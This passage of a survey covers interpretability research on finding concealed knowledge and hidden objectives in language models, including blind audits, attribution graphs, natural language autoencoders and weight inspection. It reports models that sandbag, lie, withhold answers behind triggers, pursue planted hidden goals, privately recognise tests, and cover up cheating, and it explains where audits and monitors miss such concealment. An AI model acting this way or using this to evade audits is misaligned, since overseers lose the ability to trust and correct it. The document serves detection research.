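The result was 76.9%. Overall, the head improves the model's predictions, because a word that has just appeared is often the wrong continuation. It lowers the probability of "Mary" because earlier heads predict "Mary" and the name is already in the sentence. The head seems harmful only when it is tested solely on a task where the repeated word happens to be correct.

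Other evidence supports this account. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified heads from their weights alone and identified both of these as suppressing names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a similar head in GPT-2 medium helps the model by suppressing the wrong name, "John". Whether a suppressing head hides the right answer or eliminates a wrong one depends on which word it attends to.

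#### How a suppressor develops

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed such heads through training in three Pythia models. Early in training, the models gave "John", the name that appears twice, a higher probability than the other name. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% before recovering. The paper attributes this dip to heads that copy the repeated name before the model has learned to suppress it.

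The main suppressing head in the finished 160-million-parameter model had directed less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at the point in training when accuracy was lowest. A thousand steps later it directed 85% there, and by the end of training 93%. Copying the finished head's weights into the early model raised the average margin of "Mary" over "John" from −0.75 to 0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same procedure moved the margin 68% and 41% of the way. Replacing the head's output in the finished models weakened the preference for the right name, but accuracy stayed between 78% and 99%, so other components contribute too.

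The suppressor in these models helps them answer correctly. During the dip, a model scored well below chance because it tended to copy the repeated name, without any instruction or training to withhold the other one. A score below chance can be evidence that a model is avoiding answers it knows, but it is better evidence of concealment if the score rises when the suspected trigger is absent.

#### Copy suppression in searches for concealment

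Copy suppression might explain part of the 35-component circuit in *Forbidden Facts*, where the model had to avoid a word named in its instructions. A copy-suppressing head acts when a word is in the prompt and the model is likely to predict it. The forbidden word met both conditions when it was the correct answer, which would fit the finding that the suppressors attended more to it in those cases. It would also explain why describing the model as "from California" made it less likely to answer "California".

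The study used Llama 2, so this remains a hypothesis. One test would be to put the word in the prompt without forbidding it, as in "You may say California". If the same heads still lowered the word's score, they would not be specific to the prohibition. The lie about Australia needs another explanation, because "Canberra" does not appear in the prompt.

Copy suppression also distorts removal tests. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of "Mary" and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 1. When a researcher removes the first head, the suppressing head stops subtracting, so the score falls by 2 points instead of 3. Removal can therefore make a head's contribution look smaller than it is, even when no backup head takes over. McDougall and colleagues found that the two suppressing heads account for 39% of the compensation that follows when researchers remove GPT-2 small's three main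 copying heads.

### What removal does to other abilities

Experiments on concealment usually measure side effects with a test of general knowledge, if they measure them at all. Scores fell only slightly when Huan and colleagues steered a model against lying, and when Niyigaba and colleagues removed heads linked to sandbagging. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a similar result for removing the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On 1,000 exam questions, Qwen3-32B lost 2.1 points and the other five models' scores changed by 0.7 points or less. Removing a random direction had similarly small effects. The margin of error for a single score on 1,000 questions is about 3 points, so these changes may be noise.

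There is less evidence on removing the heads that produce lies, because Huan and colleagues report exam scores only for steering. In an earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) found 46 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model through which they could make a lying model answer honestly. They emphasize that the intervention works across many prompts and divisions of the data. This shows that the effect on lying is general, but a set of heads that the model needs for every kind of instruction could pass the same test.

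Results from removing directions are a poor guide to the effects of removing heads. Removing a direction takes out one of the residual stream's several thousand dimensions, while removing a head eliminates everything the head writes. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which studied heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, removed at most 3% of heads when a model had to write text, because removing many can make its output collapse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single head or layer necessary for refusal in the models it tested, and its interventions broke the model instead of selectively removing refusal.

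#### Refusals that hide nothing

General-knowledge exams can also miss damage to closely related behavior. Models refuse some requests because the answer could be harmful and others because they don't know the answer. Only the first kind is concealment. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for an invented person's phone number, a request for a real private individual's number, and two similar requests that the model can safely answer.

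Son and colleagues compared safety refusals with refusals from ignorance. For each kind, they computed a direction, the average difference in activity between the refused prompts and their answerable counterparts. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals also recognized refusals from ignorance with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals from ignorance recognized safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. Frank, by contrast, found that the directions for political sensitivity and harmful requests were nearly perpendicular in most models.

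Son and colleagues also report that the two directions share a component with a length of 0.92–0.95 out of 1. This adds little, because it follows from the cosines. They define the shared direction as the one halfway between the two, so even perpendicular directions would share a component of length 0.71.

Removing the direction for safety refusals could therefore also make the model less likely to admit ignorance, so it might invent a phone number for a person who doesn't exist. The effect would probably be partial, since the models in Joad and colleagues' similar experiment still refused many requests unrelated to safety. A multiple-choice exam would not detect the problem, because the model never has to say that it doesn't know.

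A better test for a lying circuit would remove it and measure behaviour that resembles lying but conceals nothing, such as writing fiction, playing a character or describing a scene from someone else's viewpoint. Researchers would then remove the circuits for those behaviours and measure lying, which would provide the other half of the specificity gap.

### Whether location predicts where to edit

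In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes to a model work best in the part where a circuit search locates the behaviour. They studied facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and located 652 of them by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing disrupts the model's answer by adding noise to the subject, "The Space Needle". It then restores the original activity in a few layers and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

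They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. If $p$ is the probability of that answer before the edit and $p^*$ its probability afterwards, the edit's success is

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}$$

At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

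These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. At every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, the edits had an average score above 96%, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing was somewhat informative only on a task that closely matched it, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

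The structure of the residual stream makes this less surprising, because an edit can add a stronger signal for another city at one layer without altering the "Seattle" stored at a different layer.

#### Later results

Later studies suggest that the relation between tracing and editing success depends on the model and on how stable the trace is. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed a single fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the sentence. An unstable trace would predict editing success poorly even if the fact had a fixed location.

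*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested whether measurements that take little compute could predict when localized edits would correct an AI agent's failures better than training the agent to imitate corrections. Across five model families, none of the measurements could.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness, which is closer to concealment. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made answers more truthful, while adding vectors to 16 random heads worked much less well (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Several studies of lying and refusal omit this comparison with random heads.

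Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edits to random heads were often as effective as the edits to the chosen ones, and nearly as effective as training without restricting which heads could change. Five of the 24 single heads they picked at random were each enough on its own. The random control had therefore shown only that the chosen heads suited one kind of edit.

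A trained edit can make a head do something it never did before, so it shows where engineers can install truthfulness, which may not be where the model normally produces it. Removing heads can't add a new computation in this way. The result is therefore a stronger objection to inferring a circuit from successful steering than to inferring one from Huan and colleagues' removal of 12 heads.

In Tan and colleagues' more encouraging experiments on sandbagging, the layer that wrote most strongly along the sandbagging axis was a good guide to where their edit worked best. Their edit changed the same signal they had used to choose the layer. Hase and colleagues likewise found a relation between tracing and editing success only when the edit resembled the tracing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) also argues for choosing where to edit by what the model does there. It proposes editing the layers that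 look up a fact instead of those that later extract it for the answer, since a fact left in the residual stream might reach the output by another route.

To check independently whether a circuit has been located correctly, researchers need a model in which they already know where the information or behaviour is. Using one attribution method to judge another would only measure whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing which weights will store certain information before the model sees it, then testing whether methods for removing information target those weights. A similar model organism for lying would confine the lie to chosen heads during training, so that researchers could check whether a search finds those heads and what else the model loses without them.

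## Searching when nobody knows what is hidden

Every search described so far started with a known secret. The researchers knew that the model would lie about capitals, refuse to discuss Tiananmen or fail a test without its password. An auditor who receives a new model may not know whether it is hiding anything, and can't use most of the earlier methods without that knowledge.

Suppose a model names "Melbourne" as Australia's capital only when the prompt mentions a certain travel company. An auditor who doesn't know about this trigger can't write a contrast pair. Any two prompts that leave out the company produce "Canberra", so there is no difference to trace with activation patching. The edit that Tan and colleagues used on sandbagging models needs both honest runs and locked runs, but the auditor has no locked runs and no reason to suspect they exist.

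A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Let $\pi$ be the auditor's initial estimate of the chance that the model is hiding something, and $s$ the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

If a model had a 50% chance of hiding a secret, and a search that finds 90% of secrets found nothing, the chance would fall to 9%. But the share of secrets a search finds, $s$, depends on the kind of secret, and the auditor doesn't know what kind to expect. Researchers can estimate $s$ only by planting secrets in models and asking other people to find them.

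### Blind audits

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test at Anthropic in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

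The three successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, so the result doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful interpretability tools in this game worked by helping auditors trace odd behavior back to the training data, which outside auditors seldom have. The teams could win by describing the goal in words, so they didn't need to find a circuit.

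Other blind tests have favored black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, over white-box tools, which read its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny having it. An automated auditor then had to guess the secret. In most settings, the best method was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. White-box tools such as the logit lens also helped in some settings.

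*AuditBench* (2026) extended the comparison to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it didn't disclose when asked. An automated investigator did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools extracted useful evidence when tested alone but didn't help the investigator reach the right conclusion. The auditing team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game had a similar difficulty with its probe scores.

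These results suggest that getting a model to reveal its secret in text is often easier than finding the secret in its internal activity. The results may partly reflect how researchers train such models. A model trained to deny a secret when asked directly may have had little training in keeping it when someone else writes the start of its reply. White-box tools would be more useful for a model that keeps its secret under every prompt the auditor tries.

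### Traces in unrelated answers

An auditor who doesn't know the subject of a secret could look for side effects of concealment in ordinary text. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested this with models that hid what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. Some models were prompted to hide it, and others were fine-tuned to. The researchers asked both these models and honest ones for short stories on unrelated themes, then trained a small language model to tell which stories came from models that were hiding knowledge.

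The detectors were right 98% of the time when models had been trained to conceal information and 63% of the time when they had been prompted to. Ashok and colleagues attribute the gap to damage from training. The trained models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more. Their texts averaged 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for the prompted models. The detectors may therefore have recognized damaged writing, and gentler training might leave fewer signs for them to detect.

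An accuracy of 63% on single stories could still be useful, because an auditor would judge a model by the majority result across many stories. If the detector were right about 63% of each kind of story and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 stories would be right more than 99% of the time. But if an unfamiliar model's ordinary style causes the detector to err, it will make the same mistake on most of that model's stories, and testing more of them won't help.

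This is why the researchers also tested detectors on models and subjects that were not in the detectors' training data. The table gives the results by model size. Half the stories in each test came from honest models, so guessing would score 50%.

| Models audited | Detector trained on | Concealment by prompt | Concealment by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 7 to 12 billion parameters | The same model | Often detected, with at most 73% accuracy | — |
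| The same three models | Other models and other subjects | Missed in most cases | Above 95% |
| Qwen3, six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion | The same model | Harder to detect in larger models | Detected at every size |
| Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5 | The same model | 50% | — |

Ashok and colleagues conclude that classifiers can consistently detect when a model of around eight billion parameters is concealing information because a prompt told it to. The table supports this only for classifiers trained on text from the audited model, and an auditor would have to label that text as honest or concealing in advance.

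The failure on the largest models is also hard to interpret. The detectors gave every story the same label, so they had learned nothing, which could be due to a problem in training or an absence of traces. Larger detectors failed in the same way. The Qwen3 results are better evidence that model size matters, since they compare models from one family.

People did about as well as the detectors on concealment by prompt. Ten computer science students saw labelled examples from an eight-billion-parameter model and then judged ten new texts for each method of concealment. They were right 64% of the time for concealment by prompt and 70% for concealment by training. With only 100 judgments per method, that difference could easily be chance. The students seldom agreed on individual texts.

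All these detectors read text, so the study doesn't show that the internal traces of concealment fade as models grow. A circuit that hides facts about athletes might be inactive while the model writes a story, because the story doesn't call for those facts, so someone searching the model's activity during that time could miss the circuit too.

When a hidden prompt makes a model conceal information, Ashok and colleagues recommend running the model's weights without that prompt, which removes both the trigger and the concealment. This wouldn't help against a secret trained into the weights, such as the password locks described earlier.

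### Tracing one answer at a time

An attribution graph shows some of the steps a model took to reach one answer to one prompt, so an auditor can make one without a contrast pair. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made up of 30 million features. Each feature is inactive on most text, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas".

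For a given prompt, the input to feature $t$ is a sum over earlier features:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$, and $e_t$ covers everything else, including the gap between the substitute and the real model. Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers delete the weak arrows, manually group features with similar meanings, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the real model.

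In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph includes a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

#### The default "can't answer" circuit

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds with an apology that it can find no record of him. The graph suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

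A model that feigns ignorance might use the same "can't answer" features. An auditor could look for cases in which the "known answer" features are active but the model still says it doesn't know. However, the "known answer" features can also be active when the model doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one that he didn't write, apparently because it recognized his name. The mismatch would therefore justify further investigation, but it would be weak evidence of concealment by itself.

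Some other tests contradicted the expected account. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan did not make the model refuse. The researchers also had to change features by much more than the features normally vary, and they take this as a sign that the graph captures only part of the mechanism.

#### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they say, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they chose their published examples from these successes. An auditor who draws a graph for a suspicious answer should therefore expect to learn little from it most of the time.

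The tests in the real model are not always independent of the graph either. The intervention holds the activity of earlier layers at chosen values, so direct effects within those layers agree with the graph by construction. The authors consider changes in the model's final answer the most important evidence.

The researchers also studied a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its own training process. It avoided revealing this goal when asked, but the graphs showed some of the mechanisms it used to pursue the goal. These were built into the model's representation of the assistant character, so they could be active in conversations with no obvious connection to the goal. That would help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. However, the researchers already knew the goal, which makes it easier to recognize a feature as part of it.

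### An answer withheld through attention

Attribution graphs take the attention pattern as given, so they don't explain how the model determined where each head reads from. This matters for concealment because Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the attention pattern was where Claude 3.5 Haiku withheld an answer.

The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct answers). That is close to chance, and the average doesn't show whether the model reliably gave the wrong answer to half the questions or chose roughly at random on all of them.

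To decide where to read, an attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ at the current position with a key vector $k_j$ at each earlier one. If both are sums of features, the comparison splits into pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{f}\sum_{g} q_i^{(f)} \cdot k_j^{(g)}$$

Goel and colleagues found that refusal features in the query and harm features in the key had negative products, which lowered the correct option's attention score. The heads that normally carry the chosen letter forward therefore attended to that option less. The correct answer was still present in the model but didn't reach the position where the model wrote its reply.

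Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. On the recovery score that Tan and colleagues used for sandbagging, this is (93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) = 0.87. Anthropic presents these updates as preliminary results, but this is one of the most specific accounts of withholding in a commercial model. The work began with 129 pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger, which a blind auditor would not have.

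### Putting internal activity into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description of a model's activity at one point in a text. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activity vector $h$ and writes a short explanation. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the explanation and tries to recover the vector:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; V(h) \;\rightarrow\; \hat h = R(V(h))$$

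Anthropic trains both copies to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. A description that omits something important should lead to a worse reconstruction. But this training does not directly reward explanations for being true, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They found that the explanations still became more informative as training went on.

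#### A blind test

Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To succeed, an automated auditor had to name the single motivation behind them. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

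The improvement is large in relative terms, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. In the formula at the start of this section, if $s$ is 0.15, an audit that finds nothing only lowers the chance that the model is hiding something from 50% to 46%. For now, an NLA is useful mainly when it finds something. Its success rate could also be very different for a motivation that nobody planted.

#### Unspoken suspicion of tests

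Anthropic used NLAs on commercial models before release, mostly to look for signs that a model recognized a test without saying so. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model could have used the affair for blackmail but declined to, and it didn't mention a test. The NLA's explanations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

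Signs of this kind appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced such a suspicion there. They appeared 26% of the time on a common set of programming problems. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they appeared more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations.

The figure was below 1% in real conversations, which shows that the NLA doesn't describe everything as a test. But tests and real conversations differ in many other ways, like a badly matched contrast pair. The verbalizer is also a copy of Claude, so it might receive a description of an implausible scenario and infer for itself that it is a test. Comparing tests with real tasks written in the same style would help separate these explanations.

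#### Cheating by Claude Mythos Preview

The reports on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describe behavior closer to concealment in the sense used here. The model cheated on a training task, and the NLA's explanations described thoughts about avoiding detection. Anthropic's system card, the safety report released with the model, also describes features linked to concealment that were active when early versions covered up disallowed actions.

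Here the researchers had a suspicious action to examine, so they knew where in a long record to look. A feature's label is also only a summary of the texts that activate it. A feature labeled "concealment" might be active when a model hides its own actions, writes a detective story, or warns a user about fraud. To link the feature to the cover-up, researchers would have to suppress the feature and see whether the model reported what it had done.

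#### Checking the explanations

NLA explanations are sometimes false. In one case, the explanation quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not occur in the text. Anyone can catch this error by reading the text, but there is no such check for a false statement about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them. To confirm what they found, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other interpretability tools and varied the prompts.

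The best way to check a finding is against evidence outside the model. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLA explanations helped researchers find training data that caused this. A secret with no such source would be harder to confirm. Checking every position in a long conversation is also impractical, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each vector it reads.

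Tools that need less compute give shorter readings. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. The lens estimates how small changes at that layer affect later activity and averages the estimates over many positions. The new version discards groups of positions that produce poor readings, and in their tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning. Like an NLA, it shows what a model represents but doesn't identify the components responsible.

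### Whether the state changed the answer

A state that an NLA describes as "this may be a test" might not affect the answer, and the same is true of information that a probe reads. The blogger jaisood points out in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* that a single run can't show what the model would have said without that state.

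OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, edited a model's written reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affects its behavior. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and less frequent when they added such remarks. This is evidence that awareness of a test affects behavior, but it doesn't identify a circuit, because it doesn't show which components produce the awareness or how they influence what the model does.

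A reading can still help researchers find a circuit by suggesting the missing contrast pair. If the explanations for several suspicious answers all mention a travel company, the auditor can write prompts with and without the company's name. If adding the name changes the model's answer from "Canberra" to "Melbourne", activation patching is possible again. The method needs at least one prompt that activates the hidden information, because an NLA, like an attribution graph, can only describe activity that occurs.

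### Reading the weights directly

In principle, a researcher could avoid this problem by reading the model's weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt. The trigger would then be visible in the connections even if nobody had typed it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is difficult. A model's components communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so unrelated features can still appear strongly connected. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections that are useless or harmful to the model.

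In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused over millions of tokens because the features at their two ends were never active together. Anthropic's researchers suggested, without further evidence, that these connections were interference. If so, deleting them would leave a simpler network to study. But a connection that matters only when a secret password appears would also go unused in ordinary text, so an auditor who deleted every unused connection could delete the concealment circuit too.

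Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study such connections individually, but commercial models are vastly larger. A proof published in October 2026 also shows that some hidden abilities are hard to detect by inspection.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely by dividing the model into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved away from this goal over the previous year. The team now gives more weight to work that could affect AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehavior that models don't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

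Lindsey's reasons mainly concern what safety teams need. Newer models do more of their reasoning internally, so monitoring what they write out may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they may be able to learn that from a reading of its internal state without a full account of the circuit.

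The change is therefore weak evidence about whether concealment circuits can be found. A team can give up a slow method because of urgent work, even if the method would eventually succeed. Neel Nanda described a similar change by his team at Google DeepMind in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now tests its methods on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

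Other researchers have become more optimistic about explaining networks from their parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed, and that older tools and designs made them look muddled. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

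If this holds for current models, circuit searches could use neurons directly and avoid the errors of a substitute network. This is attractive because Li and Subramani found that circuits of neurons are more specific to one task than circuits of whole heads and blocks. Nanda objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something harmful when combined with others. Blind audits face a further difficulty because researchers infer a neuron's meaning from texts that activate it, and texts without the trigger may never show what the neuron does in a concealment circuit.
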